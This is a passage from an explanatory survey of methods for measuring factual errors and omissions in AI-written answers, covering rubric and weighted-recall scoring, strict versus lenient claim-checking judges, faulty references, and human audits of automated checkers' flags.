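The final score weights the three levels 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If an answer meets six of a level's ten checks and misses four, it scores 6/10, or 60%, on that level. If it contradicts one of those four instead of missing it, the score falls to (6 − 2)/(6 + 3 + 2), or 36%. GAMUT's score therefore combines omissions with some errors. A false statement lowers the score only if it conflicts with a check, so an invented detail on a subject outside the rubric does not lower it.

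When the paper appeared on 6 August 2026, the best of 14 models was Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 58.7%. Its score rose to 73.7% in a version that names the object in the photograph, so some of the missing content came from failing to recognise the object. The researchers also report the separate verdicts, which the final score does not show. Claude Opus 4.8 contradicted fewer checks than Gemini (2.6% against 4.1%) but missed more (38.6% against 29.2%), and it scored 53.1%.

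Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first, but it had also drafted the rubrics and judged the answers. To test whether its judging was biased towards its own answers, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 score all the answers, which produced the same ranking. Both judges used the same rubrics, however, so this test could not detect an advantage that came from Gemini's choice of facts. The human revisions to the rubrics would have reduced any such advantage by an unknown amount.

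### Weighting facts by importance

Simply counting the expected facts in an answer can give generous credit to one that doesn't answer the question. Liu and colleagues describe a response to the question of why English was not the official language of the United States. The response confirmed that the country had no official language but gave no reason, yet its recall was 34%.

Jafari and colleagues' weighted recall makes such an answer score lower if the reasons have high weights. The formula starts from the judge's 1-to-5 ratings for relevance and salience. It subtracts one from each rating and divides by four, so that each runs from 0 to 1:

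importance = *α* × (relevance − 1)/4 + *β* × (salience − 1)/4

weighted recall = total importance of the facts covered ÷ total importance of all the facts on the list

The constants *α* and *β* set how much each rating counts, and both are 1 in the researchers' combined score. These are invented ratings for the penicillin reference, with the question of how penicillin became a medicine:

| Reference item | Relevance | Salience | Importance | Covered? |
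|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleming discovered penicillin | 5 | 5 | 2.00 | yes |
| Oxford team made a usable drug | 5 | 5 | 2.00 | no |
| Mould contaminated a dish | 4 | 3 | 1.25 | yes |
| Discovery in 1928 | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | no |
| Stops bacteria building cell walls | 3 | 2 | 0.75 | yes |
| St Mary's Hospital in London | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | yes |
| Nobel Prize in 1945 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | yes |
| Some people are allergic | 1 | 1 | 0.00 | no |

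The importance column adds up to 7.75, and the five covered items add up to 4.75, so weighted recall is 61%. That is almost the same as the unweighted 62.5%, because the answer misses both one of the most important items and the least important one.

Adding either the Oxford team or the allergies to the answer would raise unweighted recall to 75%. Weighted recall would rise to 87% with the Oxford team but stay at 61% with the allergies.

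### When one missing fact spoils an answer

Wanner and colleagues argue that omitting one vital fact can matter more than omitting many peripheral ones. For example, an answer to "How many planets are there?" needs the number eight but not the statement that Venus is a planet. Ordinary recall drops by the same amount whichever of the two is missing.

Weights do not fully solve this, because enough minor facts can still outweigh a vital one. In the penicillin example, an answer that covered everything except the Oxford team would have a weighted recall of 74%, even though it would not explain how penicillin became a medicine.

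Wanner and colleagues therefore propose two stricter measures. One calculates recall over the vital nuggets alone, and the other flags any answer that lacks at least one of them. They tested both on questions with a single correct answer, using the damaged copies of GPT-4o's answers:

| Measure | Original | Key information removed | Key information falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, all nuggets | 27.7% | 19.1% | 23.5% |
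| Recall, vital nuggets only | 52.4% | 27.5% | 36.7% |
| Answers lacking a vital nugget | 54.3% | 68.1% | 68.5% |

Vital-only recall fell by almost half when the key information was removed, which was a much clearer signal than the drop in ordinary recall. The flag worked less well because it already marked more than half of the undamaged answers. The share of flagged answers also rose as much for falsified answers as for shortened ones, since an answer that gives nine planets does not cover the fact that there are eight. A missing vital nugget can therefore indicate an error rather than an omission.

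On open-ended questions, the flag was raised for 87% of the original answers and 91% of those with the key information removed, so it barely distinguished them. These questions had about ten vital nuggets each, and few answers contained them all.

An all-or-nothing rule needs a short list of indispensable facts, and models tend to make the list too long. On the 20 TREC queries for which assessors wrote their own nuggets, they labeled 59% of them vital, while GPT-4o labeled 70% of its own nuggets vital. Wanner and colleagues leave open how to set finer weights, but suggest that the weights would have to reflect what users want, which could vary with the type of question and the topic.

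## Deciding which differences from the reference are errors

A list of expected facts shows what an answer left out, but not how to treat claims that the answer adds. The MUC rule of counting every extra fill as an error suited a closed answer key, but it would penalise true additions to a paragraph about penicillin. Some later evaluators therefore separate claims that conflict with the reference from claims that the reference does not cover.

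### Supported, neutral and contradicted claims

Hu and colleagues built RefChecker around this separation in 2024. They picture the answer and the reference as two overlapping areas. Claims in the overlap can be checked against the reference, so RefChecker labels them supported or contradicted. The answer's remaining claims are neutral. The researchers set aside anything in the reference that the answer did not mention, so RefChecker measures errors but not completeness. They acknowledge that such omissions may matter for some tasks.

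The program writes each claim as a triplet of two things and the relation between them, such as (Fleming, discovered, penicillin). This makes it clear where one claim ends and the next begins, but it can drop a condition such as the date. The researchers give the example (Trump, president of, US), which was true in 2018 and false in 2022.

Six annotators labelled about 11,000 triplets from 2,100 answers by seven models. The share of neutral claims depended heavily on the task:

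| Task | Reference | Claims | Neutral claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering from memory | a passage from Wikipedia | 3,319 | 1,818 (55%) |
| Answering from search results | the retrieved passages | 3,420 | 436 (13%) |
| Summarising or extracting facts from a text | the text itself | 3,994 | 368 (9%) |

A rule with only two labels would have counted all 1,818 neutral claims in the first row as errors. Using three labels does not by itself prevent this. When Hu and colleagues compared RefChecker with earlier tools, they added the neutral and contradicted claims together and called the total the hallucination rate.

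A checker also has to tell the labels apart. Hu and colleagues tried Claude 2, a model from 2023, as the checker. Of the 2,622 claims that people had labelled neutral, it labelled 1,830 contradicted, 566 supported and only 226 neutral. They attribute this to the model's tendency to use its own knowledge instead of the reference. This checker would have badly inflated a score that counted only contradictions. GPT-4 was more reliable, labelling 75% of all claims correctly on average across the three tasks, compared with 52% for Claude 2.

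### The cost of a strict rule and of a lenient one

A strict rule counts neutral claims as errors, and a lenient rule counts only contradictions. Suppose a reference contradicts *C* claims in an answer, all of them false, and is silent on another *N* claims, of which a share *t* are true. The answer then contains *C* + (1 − *t*)*N* errors, and the two rules give:

strict count = *C* + *N*, which is too high by *tN*

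lenient count = *C*, which is too low by (1 − *t*)*N*

The lenient count is closer to the true number of errors when more than half of the neutral claims are true. The reference contradicts the penicillin answer's date of 1938 and doesn't address four of its other claims, three of which are true. The answer therefore has two errors. The strict rule counts five, and the lenient rule counts one because it misses the false date of Fleming's death.

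Comparing the counts this way treats a false alarm and a missed error as equally bad. If the claims concern drug doses, one missed error can do more harm than several false alarms.

In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of mistake. They had three small open models answer 300 questions that came with short reference answers, and an annotator labelled all 900 answers. An answer counted as wrong if any claim in it contradicted the reference or gave a specific detail that was false. The annotator could look up details that the reference did not cover. If the reference is "Paris", for example, "Paris, the capital of France" is correct and "Paris, founded in 1887" is wrong. By this standard, 401 answers were wrong and 499 were correct.

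Seven judges labelled the same answers under different prompts. The strict prompt told them to flag any claim that the reference did not support and to use no outside knowledge. The lenient prompt explained that a claim can be absent from the reference without contradicting it, and told them to flag only contradictions and specific false details. These are the results for four of the judges, added up over the three answering models:

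| Judge | Correct answers flagged, strict | Wrong answers missed, strict | Correct answers flagged, lenient | Wrong answers missed, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 381 | 4 | 76 | 47 |
| GPT-5-mini | 255 | 15 | 58 | 66 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84 | 43 | 54 | 58 |
| Llama 3 8B | 216 | 108 | 26 | 260 |

Under the strict prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 76% of the correct answers. Under the lenient prompt, it flagged 15%, and its total mistakes of both kinds fell from 385 to 123, which is 14% of all answers. This error rate is not far above the 10% rate at which two human annotators disagreed in a sample of 300 answers.

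With the lenient prompt, all seven judges made fewer mistakes in total but missed more wrong answers. The tradeoff was worthwhile for GPT-5.4, which raised 305 fewer false alarms and missed 43 more wrong answers. Llama 3 8B, a much weaker judge, missed 65% of the wrong answers with this prompt.

Even these figures may understate the risk of the lenient rule. The prompt still included an instruction to catch false details missing from the reference, but it provided no other evidence, so the judge had to recognise them from memory. A judge that only looked for conflicts with the reference would have had no basis for flagging "founded in 1887".

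The researchers also tested whether the true additions had caused the false alarms. When they removed these additions from a set of answers, the strict prompt's false alarm rate fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. Prompt length made no detectable difference. A more detailed strict prompt did not improve GPT-5-mini's labels, and a shorter lenient prompt did not make them worse.

Claude Opus 4.7 received the same strict prompt as GPT-5.4 but flagged only 84 correct answers, so it seems to have missed many additions that the prompt told it to flag. An evaluator therefore cannot tell from a prompt's wording which rule a judge will follow. Valjakka and colleagues recommend first testing each judge on a small set of human labels and stating which rule those labels follow. They collected no human labels under the strict rule, which can be the right one when a summary should contain only information from its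 source.

### Rebuilding research papers from summaries

*Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2026) applied the three labels to much longer texts. It had AI agents reconstruct 51 recent computer science papers. For each paper, an agent received a summary averaging 463 words, the figures, tables, section headings and bibliography, and the code where available. The original paper served as the reference.

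The researchers measured coverage using a rubric for each original paper, which GPT-5.4 drafted and they reviewed and corrected where necessary. Each section has 10 to 15 items on average. For a paper about the EgoLife dataset, one item requires the new version to state that six volunteers recorded a week of their lives. GPT-5.4 scores each item from 1, if the content is absent, to 5, if the description is complete and accurate. The score doesn't measure coverage alone, because a wrong detail can also lower it.

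The error count takes two steps:

1. GPT-5.4 extracts every checkable claim from the new paper and labels it supported, neutral or contradicted. It also grades each contradiction as major, such as a wrong number or an invented result, or minor, such as an exaggeration.
2. A second agent, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6, rechecks every contradiction against the original paper's text, code, figures and tables. It can change the label to supported or neutral.

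The main error score is the number of major contradictions that remain after the second step. The second step can remove false alarms but cannot find missed errors, because the agent does not recheck claims that GPT-5.4 labelled supported or neutral. The neutral label covers reasonable details that the original paper does not mention, so a plausible but false description of how the researchers cleaned their data could pass.

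These are the average results for each agent:

| Agent | Model | Coverage (1–5) | Major contradictions per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5 | 3.26 | 10.2 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 3.59 | 3.0 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.49 | 12.0 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.86 | 10.4 |
| Claude Code, team of agents | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.82 | 9.8 |

Miyai and colleagues describe a trade-off in which Claude Code covers more of the original and Codex makes fewer errors. This describes the two newer models fairly, but better coverage does not have to bring more errors. Codex covered more of the original with GPT-5.4 than with GPT-5 and made 70% fewer errors.

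The table also counts errors per paper rather than per claim. A paper that gives more specific details has more chances to contradict the original, so some of Claude Code's extra errors could come from making more claims. Using GPT-5.4 as the judge may also have affected the counts, because it labelled the claims in its own papers as well as those from the other systems. However, it also judged coverage, and it gave Claude Code the higher scores there.

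Many of the errors were probably guesses at details that the summary had left out. When the researchers repeated the test on 12 papers with summaries of about 1,490 words, Claude Sonnet 4.6's major contradictions fell from 9.8 to 2.3 per paper, and its coverage rose from 3.83 to 4.17. In the main test, about 80% of the model's contradictions were in the sections on methods and experiments, where a short summary would leave out the most.

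To validate the coverage scores, three experienced reviewers compared 72 pairs of rebuilt papers, each pair based on the same original. Their preferences had a Kendall's tau of 0.578 with the rubric scores. The researchers attribute some of the disagreement to subjective biases, such as a preference for concise writing. But a reader can have good reason to prefer a concise paper, and a rubric that rewards detail will not reflect that. The researchers also checked 97 of the major contradictions by hand and considered 96% genuine, but they did not look for errors the judge had missed.

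### Why citations are easier to compare than prose

The same study includes a comparison that needs no judge. Authors of computer science papers usually cite a source by typing a short key, such as "fleming1929", which has to match an entry in a bibliography file. A program can collect the keys from the original paper and the rebuilt one and calculate three set differences:

invented keys = keys in the new paper that are not in the bibliography file

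missing keys = keys in the original paper that are not in the new one

extra keys = keys in the new paper that are not in the original

Two keys are either identical or different, so these lists are exact, unlike lists of unmatched statements in prose.

| Agent and model | Precision | Recall | Invented keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5 | 89% | 27% | 0.0 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 86% | 43% | 0.0 |
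| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4 | 75% | 24% | 3.5 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83% | 58% | 0.2 |
| Claude Code team, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84% | 56% | 0.2 |

However, exact matching does not show which differences are errors. An invented key is an error because it points to nothing. An extra key points to a real source that the original authors chose not to cite, and citing it may be reasonable. Codex with GPT-5.4 invented no keys but had a precision of 86%, so the other 14% of its citations were extra keys. Missing keys are just as ambiguous, since an author can often choose between several sources for the same point. The comparison also ignores where a citation appears, so a real source attached to the wrong sentence still counts as a match.

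### Using the reference only to find differences

In the studies above, a claim that conflicts with the reference normally counts as an error. *DisasterVLG*, the test of disaster captions, partly relaxed this rule by checking extra claims against the photograph. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) also checks contradictions against the image. Its judge uses the reference to help find the points on which two captions differ, then uses the image to decide which caption is right on each point.

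The researchers use this method to train a captioning model by reinforcement learning. The model writes eight captions for an image, a judge scores each one, and training makes captions like the high-scoring ones more likely. Gemini 3 Pro is the judge and also writes the reference, which is another caption of the same image. The judge lists the differences between the model's caption and the reference, and decides for each difference whether the image supports the model's caption, the reference, both or neither. It then records any error in either caption and grades it as minor (mainly matters of style), medium (mainly omissions) or major (false statements).

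Suppose the new caption mentions three chairs and the reference mentions four. If the image shows three, the reference is wrong, but a grader that compared the caption only with the reference would count the difference as an error in the caption.

The researchers turn these findings into a score in two ways. Let *D* be the number of differences, *E*ₙ the weighted errors in the new caption, *E*ᵣ those in the reference, and *W* the weight of a major error:

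relative score = ½ − ½ × (*E*ₙ − *E*ᵣ) ÷ (*W* × *D*), with the fraction limited to between −1 and 1

own-errors score = 1 − *E*ₙ ÷ (*W* × *D*)

The default weights are 1, 1.25 and 1.6 for minor, medium and major errors. If the judge finds four differences, including one false statement and one omission in the new caption and one omission in the reference, then *E*ₙ is 2.85 and *E*ᵣ is 1.25. The relative score is 0.375, and the own-errors score is about 0.55.

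A model could avoid errors by being vague, so the researchers lower the score for repeated hedges such as "possibly". A caption with no differences from the reference gets a neutral score instead of full marks, because otherwise a short caption that made no specific claims could score very well.

For comparison, they trained the same model on a single overall score from 0 to 10. False claims fell quickly, but omissions rose and the captions became much shorter, especially when the judge saw no reference. The damage also appeared on a public captioning test, which reports F-measures:

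| Training | Average | Objects named | Objects counted | Spatial relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5 | 81.2 | 44.1 | 57.9 |
| Overall score, with reference | 67.9 | 79.8 | 37.0 | 57.2 |
| Overall score, no reference | 65.8 | 74.8 | 31.1 | 55.6 |
| Relative score | 71.5 | 82.8 | 49.8 | 64.2 |
| Own-errors score | 69.3 | 79.5 | 45.6 | 59.0 |

Part of this result may come from the instructions. The prompts for the overall score told the judge to penalise false claims more than omissions, and cautious captions are a natural response to that. ClaimDiff-RL also penalises false claims more, but by an explicit weight that a developer can change. The researchers tried three sets of weights with the relative score and counted the remaining errors on 160 images with human captions:

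| Weights for minor, medium and major errors | False claims per caption | Omissions per caption |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

Each increase in the weights reduced false claims and added omissions, so developers still have to decide which kind of error they mind more.

The reference was still useful, even though it did not determine what counted as an error. When the judge had a human caption to compare against one model's captions, it found 1.52 false claims and 0.80 omissions per caption. Without the human caption, it found 0.97 and 0.44 in the same captions. Some of the additional findings could be false alarms, but three experts who audited about 300 of the judge's labels agreed with 87% of them. A reference that leaves out part of the image can also cause the judge to miss it.

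The two judges' counts agreed less closely for omissions than for false claims. When the researchers had GPT-5.2 repeat the judging, its counts for individual captions correlated with Gemini's at 0.54 for false claims and 0.33 for omissions.

### When the reference is wrong

An evaluator can overrule a faulty reference only with access to better evidence, such as the image a caption describes. In medicine, this evidence can be the recording or transcript of a consultation. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) used transcripts to audit two public collections of clinician-written medical notes that evaluators commonly use as references for grading AI-written notes.

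All 98 notes in the audit differed materially from their own transcripts, with an average of 10.7 material discrepancies per note in the PriMock57 collection and 7.1 in ACI-Bench. The 53 PriMock57 notes had 1,030 discrepancies of any severity, 345 of them critical. Of the 1,030, 574 were missing facts, and most of the rest were plain errors or cases where a note had turned a doubtful statement into a firm one. In one example, "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis.

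These faults would mislead a grader in different ways. If the reference leaves out a fact that the patient mentioned, the strict rule penalises an AI note for including it, while the lenient rule does not. If the reference states a tentative diagnosis as definite, a note that correctly calls it tentative may appear to contradict the reference under either rule.

The audit sets a demanding standard, because a concise note can legitimately omit facts from the transcript, as Fox and colleagues acknowledge. The 574 missing facts are therefore not all mistakes by the clinicians, but they are still a problem for anyone who treats the notes as complete. For their own benchmark of omissions, the researchers built the lists of facts from the transcripts instead of the notes.

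References written by models can be just as unreliable. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for the mathematics and reasoning questions in MT-Bench, a widely used chatbot test, and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning.

They then measured how much the reference matters to a judge. Financial professionals wrote 160 new questions with answers, and human experts graded 1,200 responses to these questions and to a corrected part of MT-Bench. Language models graded the same responses with different references. The table shows their agreement with the experts on questions that GPT-4o could answer, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance:

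| Reference given to the judge | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|
| Correct, written by a person | 0.69 |
| Correct, written by GPT-4o | 0.61 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Deliberately wrong | 0.21 |

A wrong reference was worse than none. Writing its own reference also didn't help a judge on questions it could not answer. When GPT-4o did this and had to pick the correct one of two responses, its agreement with the experts was only 0.16. An evaluator who has a model write the list of expected facts takes the same risk, because the list may contain the same errors as the judge's own knowledge.

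In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) damaged references in several ways and recorded how LLM judges' verdicts changed. The judges labeled answers as supported, partially supported or unsupported. The questions came from ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions whose references cover several possible meanings, and TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions.

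Truncating the references lowered accuracy on ASQA by 20 to 24 percentage points and had no effect on TruthfulQA. Replacing them with references for other questions changed 34–50% of the verdicts on ASQA, but at most 5% on TruthfulQA. Irrelevant additions to the reference or the answer changed no more than 10% on either set. Each test used only 40 or 50 answers, so the figures are rough, but on ASQA, missing or wrong reference content clearly did more harm than irrelevant additions.

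Zhang kept the original labels after shortening the ASQA references, so the lower accuracy there does not mean that the judges had become worse at comparing texts. An answer that covered half of the full reference might cover all of the shortened one, and a judge that then called it fully supported was marked wrong for a sensible verdict. On TruthfulQA, the judges may have recognised the misconceptions without the reference. That would protect them from a bad reference but also make them harder to correct with a good one.

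Zhang also relabelled 60 answers by hand and disagreed with the original labels on nine, all from ASQA. One question asked when the states ratified the 13th Amendment to the US Constitution. The answer gave the correct date, 6 December 1865, but the original label was "partially supported" because the reference also mentioned the amendment's passage in January. Zhang considered the answer fully supported.

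Those nine labels reversed a comparison between two kinds of judge. One kind splits the answer into claims and checks each against the reference, and the other splits the reference and checks whether the answer covers each part. Under the original labels, judges that split the reference got 55 to 59 of the 60 verdicts right, compared with 48 to 53 for those that split the answer. Under Zhang's labels, judges that split the reference got 50 to 52 right, and those that split the answer got 54 or 55. The reversal clearly happened because judges that split the reference were better at noticing missing content, which Zhang did not consider necessary. However, the sample is small and Zhang was the only annotator.

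## Checking flagged errors by hand

A checker can flag a correct claim as an error. Many evaluations count every flagged claim as an error and every accepted claim as correct. To test that assumption, people have to review samples of both flagged and accepted claims.

### An audit of 606 flags in cardiology

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) reviewed every flag their system raised when it first checked its answers. They prepared 160 questions about four guidelines from the European Society of Cardiology, including 100 about particular patients. GPT-5.4 answered each question from memory, under instructions not to hedge. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1 mini, split each answer into claims, compared each claim with five retrieved guideline passages, and labelled the claim supported, refuted or unverifiable.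 GPT-5.4 then rewrote the answer to fix the refuted claims. The researchers ran this process three times with each of four methods of searching the guidelines.

Before any rewriting, the checker refuted claims 606 times. The audit sorted these flags into four groups:

| Finding | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The claim contradicts the guideline | 284 | 47% |
| The claim agrees with the guideline, so the checker was wrong | 235 | 39% |
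| An outside source supports the claim, and the guideline does not directly contradict it | 50 | 8% |
| The claim follows a different version of the guideline | 37 | 6% |

The researchers treat only the first group as true errors, so accepting all of the checker's flags would roughly double the error count. Excluding the last group is debatable, because a claim from a superseded guideline could still mislead a doctor. The researchers did count such claims as true errors when they remained in a final answer, and doing the same here would raise the share of true errors to 53%.

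Many of the 606 flags concern repeated claims, since all four search methods checked the same answers and similar claims came up again in later runs. The researchers grouped repeated claims within each question into rows and gave each row one verdict. This produced 160 rows, which matches the number of questions only by coincidence. A program did most of the grouping and never put claims with different numbers in the same row, because a threshold of 170 and one of 175 are different claims. The researchers overrode it by hand seven times.

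Of the 160 rows, 59 were true errors, 75 were checker mistakes, 18 had outside support and 8 reflected version differences. True errors made up 37% of the rows but 47% of the flags, because the checker flagged each one 4.8 times on average, compared with 3.1 times for each claim it wrongly refuted. The 47% indicates how far a user can trust a single flag, and the 37% is the share of the checker's distinct objections that were right. Among rows flagged under all four search methods, 56% were true errors, compared with 26% of those flagged under only one.

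The clinical expert, a practising internist named Baghirli, reviewed the 62 rows that the first audit had classed as true errors. She confirmed 59 and moved the other three to the group with outside support. The paper reports no expert review of the 75 rows classed as checker mistakes, so her review could lower the number of true errors but not raise it.

The share of flags that are real errors may be higher than the audit found. The researchers had GPT-5.4 judge all 606 flagged claims again, using the same passages. It refuted 234 of the 284 claims the audit had confirmed as errors, but also 113 of the 235 it had cleared. If all 113 were errors, 66% of the flags would be real. But the two models could instead have misread the same passages in the same way, and the researchers list these cases for re-examination.

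In 15 of the 75 rows where the checker raised a false alarm, GPT-5.4 responded by changing a correct claim into a wrong one.

### How often flags hold up elsewhere

*Factored Verification* (George and Stuhlmüller, 2023) corrects its error counts for false alarms. Four models summarised the abstracts of eight scientific papers at a time, and a language model checked each sentence against the abstracts it cited. George and Stuhlmüller then inspected about 100 of GPT-4's verdicts. They agreed with every "supported" verdict but only 66% of the "unsupported" ones, so they estimated the true number of errors as two thirds of the reported number. This lowered the average for GPT-4's own summaries from 1.26 errors to 0.84, and for Claude 2's from 2.32 to 1.55.

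This adjustment assumes that the checker missed nothing, but finding no errors in a small sample of accepted sentences is only weak evidence for that. If a random sample of *n* items contains no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. If 50 of the inspected sentences were accepted ones, up to 6% of all accepted sentences could be wrong. In a summary with ten accepted sentences, that would be up to 0.6 missed errors, not far below the researchers' total estimate of 0.84.

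In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when they audited VeriScore. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims, about half of them flagged, without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Their labels matched 97% of the "supported" verdicts and 65% of the "unsupported" ones.

False alarms are sometimes less common. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) reports that reviewers confirmed 188 of 200 "refuted" verdicts on claims in memos by four AI agents. The paper has placeholder letters where the results for accepted claims should be, so it gives no rate of missed errors.

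| Audit | Material | Flags reviewed | Flags upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masimov and colleagues | cardiology answers | 606 | 47% |
| Amatya and colleagues | biographies and other long answers | about 150 | 65% |
| George and Stuhlmüller | summaries of abstracts | part of about 100 | 66% |
| *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* | investment memos | 200 | 94% |

The share of flags that are real depends on how many errors there are to find as well as on the checker, so these percentages can't be used to rank the checkers. Suppose a checker catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct claims. If 5% of the claims are wrong, only 30% of its flags are real, but if 40% of the claims are wrong, 84% of its flags are real. For the same reason, a single factor of two thirds is unlikely to be right for all four models that George and Stuhlmüller tested, since some made more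 errors than others.

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, tested a system that checks long answers against Wikipedia. Annotators reviewed 500 claims, whether or not the system had flagged them. They first saw the same five passages as the system, then searched Wikipedia themselves if those did not settle the claim. The system's verdicts agreed with theirs 76.8% of the time, but that figure does not separate false alarms from missed errors.

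The annotations show that poor search caused some of the mistakes. For 15.4% of the claims, annotators found relevant evidence in Wikipedia that the system had failed to retrieve. The checker sometimes reached the right verdict anyway, perhaps from information learned in training. For example, it could accept that human hair is made of keratin without a passage on the subject.

### Who settles a disagreement

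An audit also depends on the reviewers being right. Wei and colleagues compared SAFE's verdicts with crowd workers' labels for about 16,000 claims from the FActScore biographies and found that they matched on 72%. The researchers then examined 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE correct in 76.

They made these decisions themselves, with full access to the internet. SAFE had searched Google, while the crowd workers had used Wikipedia. If a claim was true but missing from Wikipedia, they could side with SAFE even though the worker had correctly labelled the claim "not supported".

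Amatya and colleagues had one checker judge claims from biographies twice, first with web search results and then with the person's Wikipedia article. For models that wrote long answers, the two sets of verdicts matched on only 73–76% of the claims. Changing the evidence can therefore produce about as much disagreement as there was between SAFE and the crowd workers.

Wei and colleagues' result supports using SAFE with web search rather than crowd workers with Wikipedia, if the goal is to match what researchers would find on the web. It doesn't show that a model judges the same evidence better than a person does. The researchers also reviewed only cases where SAFE and the workers disagreed, so they would have missed any errors the two shared.

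Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, compared people and a model that had the same evidence. NIST assessors and GPT-4o each read a sentence from an answer and the first passage it cited, then decided whether the passage gave full, partial or no support. In one condition the assessors worked from scratch, and in the other they could see GPT-4o's label:

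| Condition | Queries | Judgements | Exact agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 22 | 6,742 | 56% |
| With GPT-4o's label shown | 14 | 4,165 | 72.1% |

Given how often each side used the three labels, chance alone would produce about 34% agreement in the first condition and 35% in the second. Seeing GPT-4o's label may have helped assessors notice evidence they would have missed, or it may have swayed them. The two conditions also used different queries, so seeing the label may not explain the whole increase.

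GPT-4o was more lenient than the human assessors. In the first condition, the assessors found no support in 35% of cases and GPT-4o in 18%. Another person then judged 537 of the disagreements from scratch. Depending on the condition, this person agreed with GPT-4o in 51–52% of cases, with the original assessor in 31–37%, and with neither in the rest.

Thakur and colleagues found mistakes by both the assessors and GPT-4o. Assessors sometimes overlooked evidence in the middle or at the end of a passage, or seemed to rely on what they already knew. GPT-4o sometimes ignored the end of a sentence, and it failed to distinguish police from security specialists. But some of the disagreement may reflect different standards for "partial support", which a third opinion cannot settle.

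*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) instead tested people against known answers. PhD-level specialists checked claims in long AI-written reports on their own subjects. The researchers hid 143 claims with known answers among them, most of which were sentences they had altered to introduce an error. Working alone, the specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% after they reviewed the verdicts and reasons of three AI checkers in turn.

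The specialists usually changed their verdict when they had been wrong and the first AI checker was right, and usually kept it when they had been right and the checker was wrong. However, the specialists and the checker had both been wrong on 11.2% of the hidden claims, and the specialists corrected none of these in that round.

Huang and colleagues also tested their checker on SciFact, a set of labelled scientific claims. The checker agreed with 84.6% of the labels. After the researchers reviewed the disagreements and discounted those they blamed on the labels, they put its accuracy at 94.7%. Reviewing only the disagreements can only raise the checker's score, because it leaves out claims on which the checker and the label are both wrong.

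People agree more closely when someone gives them the evidence. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had three annotators check 1,913 claims from models' answers to Japanese questions about online misinformation. Two more annotators then relabelled 50 of the claims, using the passages behind the original verdicts. Both new labels matched the original on 94% of these claims. This shows that the annotators interpreted the passages consistently, but not that they would have found the same ones. The original checks, which included choosing the evidence, cost about $7.50 per claim.

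### Errors that nobody flagged

Reviewing flagged claims cannot reveal the errors a checker missed, so in the cardiology study Baghirli also reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing any model's verdict. These came from a sample of 300 accepted claims that GPT-5.4 had already rechecked. They were all 11 claims that GPT-5.4 disputed and 89 of the other 289.

Baghirli found errors in three of the 11 disputed claims and two of the other 89. Simply dividing five by 100 would exaggerate the error rate, because disputed claims were overrepresented. Weighting each group by its share of the 300 gives:

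missed-error rate = (289/300 × 2/89) + (11/300 × 3/11) = 3.2%

All five errors were small deviations from the guideline. Two answers, for example, gave a heart rate threshold as 175 beats per minute instead of 170.

The checker accepted 14,274 claims in total, so a rate of 3.2% implies about 452 missed errors, with a 95% confidence interval of 95 to 963. Combining this estimate with the audit of flags gives:

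| | Flagged | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 284 | about 452 |
| Not errors | 322 | about 13,822 |

This adds up to about 736 errors, more than the 606 flags, so the raw count probably understated the total even though more than half of the flags were false alarms. The interval for the total runs from 379 to 1,247, so the raw count could also have been too high. The two parts of the estimate use slightly different standards, because the expert judged accepted claims for clinical correctness while the audit checked for conflicts with the guideline.

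By these figures, about 95% of the checker's verdicts were right, but it caught only about 39% of the errors. When most claims are correct, a checker can easily get a high share of verdicts right while missing many of the errors.

Missed errors also affect the study's main result, that only 1.7% of the final answers contained genuine errors. That figure includes only claims that the checker still refuted at the end. If the 452 missed errors stayed in the 1,920 answers, the answers would contain nearly one missed error for every four answers.

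Human review is still necessary even with a second automatic checker. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of Reddit's AI search tool, ran two checkers on the same 2,000 claims. One flagged 28.8% as unsupported and the other 11.0%. Only 8.7% of the claims were flagged by both, and 31.1% by at least one. The true rate could still be below 8.7% or above 31.1%, because two checkers can raise the same false alarm or miss the same error.

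### Correcting an error rate for the checker's mistakes

An evaluator who knows how often a checker makes each kind of mistake can correct its reported error rate. Sensitivity is the share of real errors that the checker flags, and specificity is the share of correct claims that it accepts. The flags consist of real errors it caught and correct claims it wrongly flagged:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

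Solving for the true rate gives:

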